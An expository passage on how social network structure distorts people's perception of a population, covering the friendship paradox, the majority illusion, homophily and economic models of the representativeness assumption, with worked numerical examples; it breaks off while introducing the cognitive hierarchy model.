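# How the structure of a social network distorts its members' picture of the population

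## How a network gives its members unrepresentative samples

People learn most of what they know about the population they live in from their social network, which includes friends, relatives, colleagues and the accounts they follow online. These contacts are rarely a random sample of the population, and a great many people often err in the same direction as a result. If the contacts were a random sample, each person's estimate would still be rough, but its error would shrink as the number of ties grew, and different people's errors would mostly cancel. Sociologists and network scientists study how the shape of a network affects its members' view of the population. Economists and game theorists study this too, because what people do often depends on what they think others are like.

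A network is a set of members and the ties between pairs of them. A tie can be a friendship, a joint publication or an exchange of email, and it runs both ways except where noted below. A member's degree is the number of ties it has, and its neighbours are the members at the other ends of those ties. Its neighbourhood sample is the set of people it can observe through its ties. The population composition is the true share of each type in the whole population, where a type can be an opinion, an income, a habit or anything else that distinguishes people. The neighbourhood sample can differ systematically from the population composition because members differ in degree and because similar members tend to have ties to each other. This tendency is homophily, which economists also call assortativity.

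### Unequal degree and the friendship paradox

Someone with forty friends appears in forty other people's neighbourhood samples, while someone with one friend appears in only one. As a result, people's friends have, on average, more friends than people do themselves. The sociologist Feld (1991) derived this in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*, and it later became known as the friendship paradox.

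The derivation is short. Go through every tie in the network and write down the member at each end. The resulting list contains everyone who appears as somebody's neighbour, with repeats, and a member of degree $k$ appears on it $k$ times. Its length is therefore the sum of all the degrees. Now average the degrees of the people on the list. A member of degree $k$ contributes $k$ entries, each worth $k$, which makes $k^2$ in all, so

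$$\text{average degree of a neighbour} = \frac{\sum k^2}{\sum k} = \frac{\text{mean of squared degrees}}{\text{mean degree}} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}.$$

The average neighbour in a network has more ties than the average member, unless all members have the same number of ties. The gap grows as the number of ties varies more between members.

Take twenty people, of whom eight have one tie, six have two, four have three and two have four.

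| Ties per person | People | Share of population | Appearances as a neighbour | Share of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40% | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% | 12 | 30% |
| 3 | 4 | 20% | 12 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 8 | 20% |
| Total | 20 | 100% | 40 | 100% |

Suppose a network has 20 people, of whom 8 have one tie, 6 have two, 4 have three and 2 have four. The mean degree, or number of ties per person, is 40/20 = 2. The squared degrees sum to 8 + 24 + 36 + 32 = 100, so their mean is 5, and the average degree of a neighbour is 5/2 = 2.5. People with a single tie make up two fifths of the population but only one fifth of the neighbours its members see, counting a person once for each tie.

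The same arithmetic applies outside networks. If a college runs one class of 90 students and one of 10, the average class has 50 students, but the average student is in a class of 82, because 90 of the 100 students are in the large class. Feld treated the friendship paradox as an example of the same effect, along with people's experience of beaches and parks as more crowded than they usually are.

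His data came from friendships that the sociologist James Coleman had recorded in American high schools. At a school called Marketville in the study, 146 girls named at least one friend who also named them. They averaged 2.7 such friends, and their friends averaged 3.4. Eighty girls had fewer friends than their friends did on average, 41 had more and 25 had the same number.

A second average takes the mean degree of each member's neighbours and then averages these means, so that each member, rather than each tie, counts once. This is closer to what a typical member sees. It also never falls below the mean degree, since a tie between members of degree $a$ and $b$ adds $a/b + b/a$, which is at least 2, to the sum of these means. Lee and Jo (2026) stress in their survey, *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, that the tie-by-tie average depends only on the list of degrees, while the member-by-member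 average also depends on who has ties to whom.

Feld showed how much this can matter with an example of sixteen people, four with three friends each and twelve with one. The mean degree is 1.5 and the tie-by-tie average is 2.0, however the friendships are arranged. If the four popular people befriend only one another and the other twelve pair off, everyone has exactly as many friends as their friends have, and the member-by-member average is 1.5. If each popular person instead befriends three of the unpopular ones, the member-by-member average rises to 2.5, and twelve of the sixteen have fewer friends than their only friend has.

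So the popular version of the paradox, that *most* people have fewer friends than their friends do, does not follow from the mathematics. *Friendship-paradox paradox* (Lee, 2025) gives an example with five people, all tied to one another except for one pair. Three of them have four ties and two have three. Both averages over neighbours (3.67 and 3.7) exceed the mean of 3.6, yet only two of the five people fall below the average of their own neighbours. The share of people below their neighbours' average is 43 per cent in a network of 115 American college football teams, and 85 per cent in a karate club of 34 members, where degrees are far more unequal. Feld knew of such exceptions and thought them contrived. Lee and Jo report that the share is well above half in most real networks.

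Some people would have fewer friends than average even if their network gave them an unbiased sample. In Marketville, 56 per cent of the girls had fewer friends than the school's true average of 2.7, because a few very popular girls pulled that average up. The sampling bias is the gap between 2.7 and 3.4, the average number of friends that the girls' friends had.

### Traits that go with degree

Number of friends is a rather special thing to be wrong about. The sampling problem spreads to other traits through a small change in the calculation. Keep the same list of neighbours and average some trait $x$ over it instead of degree. The result is

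$$\text{average trait of a neighbour} = \text{mean of } x + \frac{\text{covariance of } x \text{ and degree}}{\text{mean degree}}.$$

The list overstates a trait that is more common among well-connected people, understates one that is less common among them, and is right on average if degree and trait are unrelated. Suppose that among the twenty people above, the six with three or four ties drink heavily. They are 30 per cent of the population but account for 20 of the 40 appearances, so half of all the people whom members see are heavy drinkers. Lee and Jo cite published cases involving researchers' publication counts, the "likes" social media users receive, and happiness. On platforms where following runs one way, the relevant count is a person's followers, because those are the people who see them.

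The formula applies to the tie-by-tie average. In the member-by-member average, a person's weight depends on how many other ties their neighbours have, because someone's only friend supplies their entire sample, while one friend among ten supplies a tenth of it. People with a large weight in one average usually have a large weight in the other, but Lee and Jo cite work by Evtushenko and Kleinberg showing cases where a trait looks too common on the first average and too rare on the second. A positive correlation between a trait and degree is therefore a strong reason to expect over-representation in what members see, but does not guarantee it.

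The extreme case is a network of ten people in which one, the hub, has ties to the other nine, who have no ties among themselves. Only the hub has the trait, so the true rate is 10 per cent. Each of the nine finds the trait in 100 per cent of their neighbours, and the hub finds it in none. The trait therefore appears in 50 per cent of all observations of a neighbour, and the average member finds it in 90 per cent of their neighbours. Feld used the same network to show how far the friendship paradox can go. Its members have 1.8 friends on average, the average friend has 5, and the average member's friends have 8.2.

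All nine spokes see the same one person, so even if they pooled everything they had seen, they would still arrive at 100 per cent. Small random samples would err in both directions, so nine people comparing notes would do better than one.

### The majority illusion

The best-known statement of this effect for a trait that people either have or lack is Lerman, Yan and Wu's *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (2016). They measured its strength as the fraction of members who see the trait in more than half of their neighbours, even though it is rare in the network as a whole. Their opening illustration shows a network of fourteen members twice, with the same ties but a different set of three members having the trait. In the first drawing, all eleven of the others see the trait in at least half of their neighbours, while in the second, none of them does.

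To find out what strengthens the illusion, they built artificial networks of 10,000 members. Some were scale-free, meaning that the number of members with degree $k$ falls off as a power of $k$, so most members have few ties and a few hubs have very many. They gave the trait to 5 per cent of members at random, then gradually raised the correlation between trait and degree. To do this, they repeatedly picked one member with the trait and one without, and swapped the trait if the one without it had more ties. They similarly rewired ties, without changing anyone's degree, to vary whether well-connected members were tied to each other or to poorly connected ones.

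The illusion that most people have a trait was stronger when the trait was correlated with degree (a member's number of ties), when high-degree members tended to have ties to low-degree ones (a network that is disassortative by degree), and when degree was more unequal. In the most unequal networks, 60 to 80 per cent of members could see the trait in a majority of their contacts when only 5 per cent of all members had it.

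Feld's sixteen-person network shows why the second condition matters so much. Suppose the four popular people, a quarter of the population, have the trait. If they befriend only each other, four of the sixteen people see the trait in most of their friends. If each of them instead has three unpopular friends, twelve do. People with the trait account for half of all appearances as friends either way, but in the second arrangement they are seen by people who have no other friends.

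Lerman and colleagues repeated the exercise on six real networks, including email at Enron, mutual followers on Twitter and links between political blogs. In the disassortative networks, when 20 per cent of members had the trait, up to 60 or 70 per cent of members saw it in a majority of their contacts. The researchers assigned the traits themselves and raised the correlation with degree as high as they needed, so the results show how much distortion such networks permit. How much distortion people actually meet depends on how real opinions and habits correlate with degree, which the researchers did not measure.

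*The Transsortative Structure of Networks* (2019) adds another condition, whether the neighbours of a single member tend to have similar degrees. When they do, hubs are concentrated in some members' samples instead of being spread thinly over everyone's, and more members see a majority. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a small example, the karate club, in which eight of the 34 members have a trait and 24 of the other 26 find it in at least half of their friends.

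A network can mislead its members even when they all have the same number of ties. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* (Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi, 2025) defines a member as under majority illusion if the majority opinion among its neighbours differs from the majority opinion in the network, with no even split in either. The paper proves that a weaker version, in which an even split in one of the two also counts, can affect more than half the members of *any* network, given a suitable placement of two opinions. The main argument places the opinions so that as few ties as possible join people who agree. Nobody can then have more agreeing than disagreeing neighbours, since switching that person's opinion would have reduced the number of such ties further. Every member of the larger camp therefore has at least half of its neighbours in the smaller one. (The case of two equal camps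 needs a separate argument.) Even the strict illusion can affect most members of some networks where everyone has the same number of ties, but not where everyone has exactly two ties or where everyone has a tie to everyone else.

If some placement of opinions can mislead most members of nearly every network, the next question is how likely such placements are. In *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) study how the probability that more than half the members are under majority illusion changes as a random network grows without limit. They say the illusion "vanishes" when that probability goes to zero, though a sizeable minority of members may still be misled.

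When the trait is assigned to members at random, regardless of degree, the illusion disappears in all the growing networks studied. Each neighbourhood is then a fair sample, which gives the wrong majority less than half the time, and most pairs of members share no neighbours, so their errors are uncorrelated. This argument doesn't apply to the wheel, because every other member's sample includes the hub.

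When a trait depends on degree, whether the illusion occurs depends on the shape of the network. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, where every pair of members has the same independent chance of a tie, degrees cluster around their mean and the illusion vanishes for any trait held by a clear minority. Venema-Los and colleagues claim that it vanishes for all minorities, which is too strong, because their proof assumes that a neighbour has the same distribution of ties as anyone else. A neighbour in such a graph has on average one more tie, which is a mild form of the friendship paradox. That difference can produce the illusion when the split is close. For example, if the mean degree is ten and the trait becomes more likely with each tie, so that 46 per cent of members have it, about 55 per cent see a majority of their neighbours with it.

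In a scale-free network the result can reverse. In one example, members are scattered over a plane and given random weights, and ties are likelier between members who are close together or heavy. Anyone with more than ten ties has the trait. At most about 21 per cent of members have it, yet at least 55 per cent see it in a majority of their neighbours, and the probability that most members are misled goes to one. The cause is a very strong friendship paradox. A randomly chosen member has less than a 1 per cent chance of having a weight that brings 120 ties or more on average, while a randomly chosen neighbour has about a 95 per cent chance.

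That example is deliberately extreme, with parameters that make the calculation easy. Half the members can expect about two ties or fewer, while the mean is around a hundred. Venema-Los and colleagues leave open how far the parameters can move from these values before the effect disappears. Their theorem establishes that hubs alone can mislead most of a very large population, but not that ordinary social networks have hubs of this size.

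### Homophily

In the examples so far, the trait was related only to how many ties a member had, not to whom they were tied. The second source of bias is that people see others like themselves. It appears on its own in the version of Feld's sixteen in which the four popular people befriend only each other, if those four have the trait. They see it in 100 per cent of their neighbours, and the other twelve see it in none. Averaged over all sixteen people, the samples give the true figure of 25 per cent, although each individual sample is wrong.

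Usually the separation is partial. Suppose that in a population of 300, 200 people hold one opinion and 100 hold another, and that any two people have a tie with probability 0.6 if they agree and 0.3 if they disagree. A member of the majority can expect about 0.6 × 200 = 120 ties to people who agree and 0.3 × 100 = 30 to people who don't, so about 80 per cent of their contacts belong to the majority. A member of the minority can expect about 0.6 × 100 = 60 ties to people who agree and 0.3 × 200 = 60 to people who don't, so about 50 per cent of their contacts belong to the majority. The majority's actual share of the population is 67 per cent, which the first sample overstates and the second understates.

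Homophily multiplies the odds of meeting a member of one's own group by the ratio of the within-group tie rate to the between-group tie rate, here 0.6/0.3 = 2. The majority outnumbers the minority 2 to 1, but majority members see a ratio of 4 to 1 and minority members see 1 to 1. Only the ratio of the tie rates matters, so having more or fewer ties at the same ratio does not change either group's picture. With a ratio of 4, the minority of one third would see itself as a majority of two thirds.

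Hubs and homophily bias people's samples in different directions. A hub biases nearly everyone's sample towards whatever the hub is like, while homophily makes each group see its own opinion as more common than it is. Homophily of this simple kind therefore does not, on its own, put most of a large, well-connected population under majority illusion. Members of the majority correctly see their own side ahead but overestimate its lead, so only members of the minority can be wrong about which side is ahead.

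In practice, homophily and unequal degree occur together. In the population of 300, members of the majority have about 150 ties each and members of the minority about 120, because there are more like-minded people for the majority to meet. The majority therefore gains from unequal degree as well, and makes up 71 per cent of all appearances. Lerman and colleagues treat homophily as an established explanation for why people overestimate how common their own traits are, and propose the majority illusion as another mechanism that can work without homophily.

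### Samples and beliefs

All of these figures describe who is connected to whom, and they would be the same if nobody in the network ever formed an opinion about the population. If all of a spoke's neighbours have the trait, the person at that spoke has a sample that overstates the trait's prevalence by 90 percentage points, but whether that person holds a mistaken belief depends on what they conclude from the sample.

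Feld noted in a footnote that someone who understands the friendship paradox can correct for it by weighting each friend by one over that friend's number of friends, which cancels the friend's over-exposure. For the twenty people above, the weights on the forty appearances as a neighbour sum to 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20, and 40/20 gives the true mean degree of 2. The heavy drinkers' weights sum to 6, and 6/20 gives the true 30 per cent. Homophily can be corrected in the same way if the ratio of tie rates is known. If that ratio is 2, a member of the majority who sees 4 majority members to 1 minority member divides the majority side by 2 and gets 2 to 1. A member of the minority who sees 1 to 1 divides the minority side by 2 and also gets 2 to 1.

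The corrections require information that the sample does not always contain. A person may have a fair idea of how many friends a friend has, but much less idea of how often strangers who disagree become friends. Reweighting also cannot correct a sample of one. The spoke's only neighbour has the trait, so its estimate is 100 per cent whatever the weight. A spoke that knows its neighbour is a hub can tell that its sample is unrepresentative, but it cannot learn from that sample what the other eight are like.

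## Treating the neighbourhood as the population

Economists who model people on networks often assume that each person treats their neighbours as representative of the whole population, without correcting for the bias in that sample. This is called the representativeness assumption.

### The assumption

Let $F$ be the population composition and $L_i$ the composition of agent $i$'s neighbourhood sample. If $\hat F_i$ is what agent $i$ believes the population composition to be, the agent makes the representativeness assumption when

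$$\hat F_i = L_i.$$

The agent is right about $L_i$, and can make this mistake without miscounting friends, forgetting them or being lied to by them. The agent's miscalibration, the systematic gap between perceived and true composition, is exactly the gap between $L_i$ and $F$. In the population of 300 with a two-thirds majority, members of the majority would believe that 80 per cent of people agree with them, and members of the minority would believe that opinion is evenly split.

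The opposite of the representativeness assumption is sampling awareness, which means knowing how one's sample is biased and correcting for it. People can also fall in between. In *Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022) mostly study people who fully make the representativeness assumption, but they also consider people whose picture of society is a weighted average, with weight $\varepsilon$ on what they see around them and $1-\varepsilon$ on the truth.

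### False consensus, double counting and small samples

The representativeness assumption is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, psychologists' finding that people who do something, or hold some opinion, think it more common than other people do. The effect is a pattern in beliefs, while the assumption is a way of arriving at them. With homophily, the assumption produces the effect. In the population of 300, one side puts the majority opinion at 80 per cent and the other puts it at 50. With a hub, the assumption can produce the reverse. In the network of ten people where only the hub has the trait, the other nine would conclude that everybody has it, and the hub would conclude that nobody else does. The false consensus effect can also arise with no network at all, for example because people treat their own choice as evidence of what others would choose, so finding it in a survey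 does not establish that people treat their neighbourhoods as representative.

Correlation neglect is the mistake of counting one source twice. If two friends tell you that a restaurant is good, and both are repeating the same review, you have one opinion but may think you have two. *The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) makes the representativeness assumption in a model of how people reason about one another, and calls that assumption closely related to correlation neglect. The two errors can occur together, but they are different and have different remedies. A member of the majority in the population of 300 might have 150 contacts who all made up their minds independently, which would leave nothing to double-count, but 80 per cent would still be the wrong answer. The nine people around the hub would make both mistakes if they treated nine reports about the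 hub as reports about nine people.

Game theorists use "correlation neglect" for a slightly different error, in which a player knows how common each type of opponent and each action is but misjudges which types take which actions. Frick and colleagues point out that this error does not change behaviour in the games they study, whereas the representativeness assumption does.

Lack of data is a separate problem, because a larger sample corrects it. In Frick and colleagues' model, each person has, in effect, infinitely many contacts, so chance plays no part in what they see. All of their error comes from who those contacts are, and meeting more people from the same circle would not reduce it.

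The representativeness assumption is probably most closely related to selection neglect. In laboratory experiments, subjects often take information at face value without asking how it was selected. People who assume their neighbours are representative make the same mistake, because their place in the network determines whom they observe.

### Popular people and strategic complements

The mistake matters more when people act on it. A situation has strategic complements if each person wants to do more of something when others do more of it. Drinking at parties may be an example, and so may studying, if it is easier among people who study. In these situations, anyone who misjudges how much others do will also misjudge how much to do themselves.

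Jackson (2019), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, worked out what happens when the friendship paradox causes the misjudgement. In his first example, twelve people each choose solid or plaid. They want to match the majority, and follow their own taste only to break a tie. Eight prefer plaid, and if everyone could see the whole group, all twelve would choose plaid in the next round. But the four who prefer solid have the most friends, so three quarters of the group see at least as much solid as plaid among their friends. After a few rounds of copying what they see, all twelve choose solid.

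This works only because Jackson gave the popular people a preference for solid, much as Lerman and colleagues gave their trait to the members with the most ties. If the four popular people had split evenly, the result would have had no predictable bias. He wanted a reason for popular people to behave differently from others to begin with.

In Jackson's model, each agent $i$ chooses a level of activity $x_i$ and receives

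$$\theta_i x_i + a\,d_i\,x_i M - \frac{c}{2}x_i^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the agent's own taste for the activity, $d_i$ is the agent's degree, $M$ is the average activity of other people, $a$ is the strength of the complementarity and $c$ sets how quickly the cost rises. (A further term covers the good or harm that everyone's activity does to everyone else. It affects how well off people are, but not what they choose.) The best choice is

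$$x_i = \frac{\theta_i + a\,d_i M}{c}.$$

Jackson explains that people with more ties do more because each tie adds someone whose activity makes their own more rewarding.

The representativeness assumption enters through $M$. Suppose for now that taste and degree are unrelated, and average the last equation over whichever group an agent uses to judge what others do. If $D$ is the average degree in that group and $\bar\theta$ the average taste, then $M = (\bar\theta + aDM)/c$, which gives

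$$M = \frac{\bar\theta}{c - aD}.$$

The model requires $c$ to be larger than $aD$, because otherwise each increase in activity sets off a larger one and activity never settles. Someone with an accurate view uses the population's mean degree as $D$, while someone who takes their neighbours for the population uses the average degree of a neighbour, which is larger.

The twenty people from the friendship paradox example have a mean degree of 2, and their neighbours have a mean degree of 2.5. If $a = 1$, $c = 4$ and $\theta = 24$ for everyone, people with accurate views put the average activity of others at $24/(4-2) = 12$. Under the representativeness assumption, people put it at $24/(4-2.5) = 16$.

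| Ties per person | People | Activity with accurate views | Activity under the representativeness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| Average over people | | 12 | 14 |
| Average over neighbours | | 13.5 | 16 |

When people treat their neighbours as typical of the population, everyone does more than they would with accurate views, including the eight people with only one tie. The true average rises from 12 to 14, and people believe it is 16. Neighbours are more active than the population even when views are accurate (13.5 against 12), but people then correct for the difference. When they don't, they do more in response, and those with the most ties increase their activity most, which raises the activity everyone sees. Jackson simplifies by having agents respond to the average activity of neighbours across the network,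 so the model ignores differences between one person's particular friends and another's.

The effect grows if people can choose how many ties to have. Those who most enjoy an activity gain most from company, so they form more ties, and taste becomes correlated with number of ties. Suppose the average taste is still 24 in the population but 27 among neighbours. People then estimate the average activity of others at $27/1.5 = 18$, and the true average rises to 15.

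The model calls for some caution because its result depends on degree appearing in the payoff. If people cared equally about average activity however many ties they had, popular people would behave like everyone else, and the friendship paradox would not distort people's perceptions unless taste were directly linked to degree. The assumption seems reasonable for drinking at parties, since someone who goes to more parties has more occasions to drink. It is less obvious for tax evasion.

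Second, people would behave the same way if they cared only about their friends' activity and made no mistake. A student who drinks to keep up with friends and one who drinks to keep up with a misjudged campus norm both respond to the figure of 16, so you can't tell from their drinking which of them is mistaken. The two cases differ in their outcomes. Someone with one tie who takes 16 to be the norm expects a payoff of 200 but gets 180, because the real average is 14. Jackson notes that people who make this mistake are always disappointed. They can still be better off for it. If everyone had judged the norm correctly, the same person would get only 162, because other people's activity benefits them and nobody takes that benefit into account when choosing. If the activity does enough harm to others, the mistake leaves everyone worse off.

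A laboratory experiment can separate the two explanations because the experimenter controls the payoffs and what people can see. *The friendship paradox* (2026) reports an experiment that compared 320 subjects across treatments, including one where they saw only their neighbours and one where they had full information. Subjects had everything they needed to correct for the bias. If people treat their neighbours as representative, they should choose higher actions on average when they see only their neighbours, and if they correct for the bias, there should be no difference.

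### Assortativity neglect

Frick and colleagues study the other source of bias, homophily. Everyone in their model is equally popular, so the friendship paradox plays no part. They call the representativeness assumption in this setting assortativity neglect, because people overlook that their society is assortative.

The main example is about income and education. Incomes $\theta$ follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. People live among others of similar income, and the incomes of two people who interact have a correlation of $\rho$, between 0 and 1. The contacts of someone with income $\theta$ have an average income of $\mu + \rho(\theta - \mu)$ and a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. If $\mu = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a person with an income of 12 meets people whose incomes average 11, and a person with an income of 8 meets people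 whose incomes average 9. The variance among contacts is 0.75 for both.

Each person decides how much to invest in education. The best choice for someone with income $\theta$ is

$$s(\theta) = \theta + \beta \times (\text{average investment in society}) + \gamma \times (\text{average investment among contacts}).$$

Richer people invest more to begin with. The coefficient $\beta$ covers reasons to care about society as a whole, such as competition for college places and jobs, and $\gamma$ covers reasons to care about one's contacts, such as learning from classmates. Neither coefficient is negative, so investments are strategic complements, and the two sum to less than 1.

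In a Nash equilibrium, everybody's choice is the best response to what others really do. With assortativity neglect, people see correctly what their contacts invest, but use that figure for society as well, and the rule becomes

$$s(\theta) = \theta + (\beta + \gamma) \times (\text{average investment among contacts}).$$

To solve either version, suppose that each unit of income above the mean adds $k$ units of investment. A person's contacts are on average only $\rho$ times as far from the mean as the person is, so their investment is $k\rho$ above average for each unit of that person's income. In the Nash equilibrium only the coefficient $\gamma$ applies to this difference, so $k = 1 + \gamma\rho k$. With neglect both coefficients apply, so $k = 1 + (\beta+\gamma)\rho k$. Hence

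$$k_{\text{Nash}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\rho}, \qquad k_{\text{neglect}} = \frac{1}{1-(\beta+\gamma)\rho},$$

and the variance of investment in society is $k^2\sigma^2$ in each case. Average investment is $\mu/(1-\beta-\gamma)$ in both.

With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the average investment is 50. In the Nash equilibrium, the person with an income of 12 invests 52.2 and the person with an income of 8 invests 47.8. With neglect, they invest 53.3 and 46.7. The variance more than doubles, from 1.23 to 2.78.

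What people see and what they do reinforce each other. The richer person's contacts invest 51.7 on average and the poorer person's invest 48.3, and each assumes this is the average for the whole society. The richer person therefore overestimates the competition and invests more, while the poorer person underestimates it and invests less. Their contacts do the same, which widens the gap between what the two see. Frick and colleagues suggest imagining successive generations, each watching the one before. If the first generation ignored everybody else, each unit of income would add 1 unit of investment. It would add 1.4 in the next generation, then 1.56, then 1.62, and eventually settle at 1.67.

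In Frick and colleagues' model, homophily leads the rich and the poor to make equal and opposite errors, so average investment does not change. In Jackson's model, hubs lead everyone to err in the same direction, so the average changes. Only Frick and colleagues' model produces a false consensus effect, because everyone in Jackson's example believes the same figure of 16, whatever they do themselves.

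Neglect also magnifies the effect of changes in society. Suppose people care only about society as a whole, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0$. In the Nash equilibrium, the variance of investment is then 1 however much people sort by income, because their choices don't depend on who their contacts are. With neglect, the variance is 2.78 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 5.17 when $\rho$ is 0.7. If people instead care only about their contacts ($\beta = 0$), neglect does not change behaviour, because nobody acts on a belief about society.

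As Frick and colleagues say, full neglect by everybody is an extreme assumption. Milder neglect has a similar but smaller effect. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ as before, if everyone gives equal weight to the truth and to what they see, $k$ is 1.33, between the Nash value of 1.11 and the 1.67 of full neglect. If instead half the people neglect assortativity and half know the truth, $k$ is 1.53 for the first half and 1.13 for the second. Those who know the truth still end up slightly further apart than they would if everyone knew it, because some of their contacts neglect assortativity.

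### Two errors about inequality

Besides estimating how much others invest, people may want to know how unequal incomes are. Frick and colleagues assume that people cannot see their contacts' incomes and have to infer them from how much those contacts invest. This leads to two errors with opposite effects.

The incomes of a person's contacts vary less than incomes in the whole population, with a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Anyone who treats their contacts as representative will therefore think society is more equal than it is.

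The second is an error of attribution. Someone who believes that everybody meets a representative sample also believes that everybody's contacts invest the same amount on average, so only income can explain why people invest different amounts. In fact, a person with one more unit of income invests $k$ units more partly because of the income itself and partly because their contacts are richer. The observer attributes all $k$ to income, which makes incomes look more spread out than they are. Frick and colleagues compare this mistake to the fundamental attribution error in social psychology, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

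Together, the two errors give a perceived income variance of

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{[1-(\beta+\gamma)\rho]^2}.$$

The numerator contains the statistical error and the denominator contains the attribution error. With a true variance of 1 and $\rho = 0.5$:

| $\beta+\gamma$ | Investment per unit of income ($k$) | Income variance among contacts | Perceived income variance |
|---|---|---|---|
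| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 2.08 |

If people don't respond to each other, only the statistical error is present and they see three quarters of the true variance. When $\beta+\gamma$ is 0.2, they still underestimate the variance slightly, and when it is 0.8, they estimate the variance at twice its true value. The errors cancel when $\beta+\gamma$ is about 0.27. More generally, people overestimate inequality when $2(\beta+\gamma)/(1+(\beta+\gamma)^2)$ is greater than $\rho$, that is, when they influence each other strongly relative to how much they sort.

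In this example everyone perceives the same variance, but rich and poor people disagree about the average. The true mean income is 10. When $\beta+\gamma$ is 0.8, the person with an income of 12 estimates it at 10.33 and the person with an income of 8 estimates it at 9.67. If they could see their contacts' incomes directly and generalised from those, they would estimate 11 and 9. Stronger complementarities make people's estimates of the average more accurate because their contacts' behaviour partly reflects that of more distant people, who are closer to average. Stronger complementarities also inflate the spread that people perceive.

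People can therefore hold wrong beliefs even when their behaviour is correct. If $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, they invest exactly what they would in the Nash equilibrium but still think that the variance of income is 2.08.

### Why nothing looks wrong

Frick and colleagues ask whether a person who neglects assortativity can always explain what they see by assuming that everyone else is choosing sensibly. The explanation must reproduce the distribution of investment that the person observes, and every choice in it must be the best one for whoever makes it, given the society the person imagines.

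When $\beta+\gamma = 0.8$, a person with an income of 12 sees contacts whose investment averages 51.67, with a variance of 2.08, and believes that everyone in society sees the same. Under that belief, somebody with income $\theta'$ should invest $\theta' + 0.8 \times 51.67$, or $\theta' + 41.33$. Incomes with a mean of 10.33 and a variance of 2.08 would then produce investment with a mean of 51.67 and a variance of 2.08, which fully explains what the person sees. The person also underestimates how unusual their income is, placing it about 1.2 standard deviations above the perceived mean when the true figure is 2.

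Frick and colleagues prove that each person has exactly one such explanation, however strongly society sorts. They suggest that this may make the misperception especially persistent. People can reach the same conclusions about income even if they recognise that others see society differently.

People can't discover the mistake from their contacts' behaviour alone, but other information could expose it. If the person with an income of 12 learned what their contacts earn, they would see that each extra unit of income goes with 1.67 extra units of investment, when their explanation allows for only 1. Comparing what they see with the person on 8, who sees an average of 48.33, would also show that the two neighbourhoods differ, as would a published national average. Payoffs might reveal the mistake too, as Jackson's disappointed people suggest, but the returns to education arrive years after the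 choice. The result is strongest where people can see behaviour but not its causes, and weaker where incomes, opinions or habits are visible.

### Strategic substitutes

Actions are strategic substitutes when each person wants to do less of something as others do more of it. Education could be an example if a larger supply of graduates lowers what employers will pay for a degree. In Frick and colleagues' model, strategic substitutes correspond to a negative $\beta$.

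Assortativity neglect then reduces the dispersion of investment. The richer person still overestimates how much society invests, but now concludes that a degree will be worth less and invests less. The poorer person sees less investment, expects a degree to be worth more and invests more. With $\beta = -0.6$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of investment is 1.23 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.69 with neglect. More sorting can raise the Nash variance while lowering the variance with neglect. At $\rho = 0.7$, they are 1.35 and 0.61.

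When $\beta+\gamma$ is below zero, as it is here, the errors about inequality no longer offset each other. Having richer neighbours discourages investment, so people's investments differ by less than their incomes do. An observer who attributes all of the difference in investment to income underestimates inequality for this reason too. The perceived variance is 0.52, while the true variance is 1.

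Jackson's version with substitutes concerns a good that neighbours can share, such as a book that one friend buys and lends to the rest. If someone with $d$ ties thinks that each neighbour will buy the book with probability $\pi$, the chance that none of them does is $(1-\pi)^d$, and the person buys it if it is worth more to them than its price divided by that chance. People with many ties can usually count on somebody else to buy, so they buy less often, and they are also the people others see most. Members who judge by their neighbours therefore underestimate how much the population buys, and buy more themselves. The friendship paradox raises activity here too, but by making others look less active than they are instead of more. If people choose how many ties to have, the direction of the effect is unclear, since those who value the good most may want more ties, but having more ties gives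 them more reason to let others buy.

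## The Connected Minds model: beliefs about how deeply others reason

In Jackson's model and in Frick and colleagues', people misjudge how much others do and respond to the mistaken figure. In many situations people also have to predict how others will reason. A trader deciding when to sell, for example, needs some idea of how far ahead other traders are thinking. A person's strategic depth is the number of steps they take in reasoning about other players' reasoning, and it varies from person to person. If friends tend to be alike in strategic depth, people may misjudge it for the same reason that they misjudge income. *The Architecture of Illusion*, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, develops this idea into the Connected Minds model.

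### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists often study how deeply people reason about each other's choices with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than 67. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess more than about 45. Repeating this reasoning leads to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0.

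According to *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), the average guess in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, and it moves close to 0 only if the same group plays several times. In the paper's data, one sample of game theorists averaged 19, American high-school students 33 and a group of chief executives 38.

A natural explanation is that people stop reasoning after a few steps. Level-k models start from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others and picks any number with equal chance, so level-0 guesses average 50. Every player from level 1 up believes that all the others are exactly one level below. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, or 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and so on.

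Camerer and colleagues replaced that belief with a more realistic one. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player knows that there are both level-0 and level-1 players, and knows how many there are of each relative to the other. In general, if $f(h)$ is the true share of players at level $h$, a level-$k$ player believes that the share at each level below $k$ is
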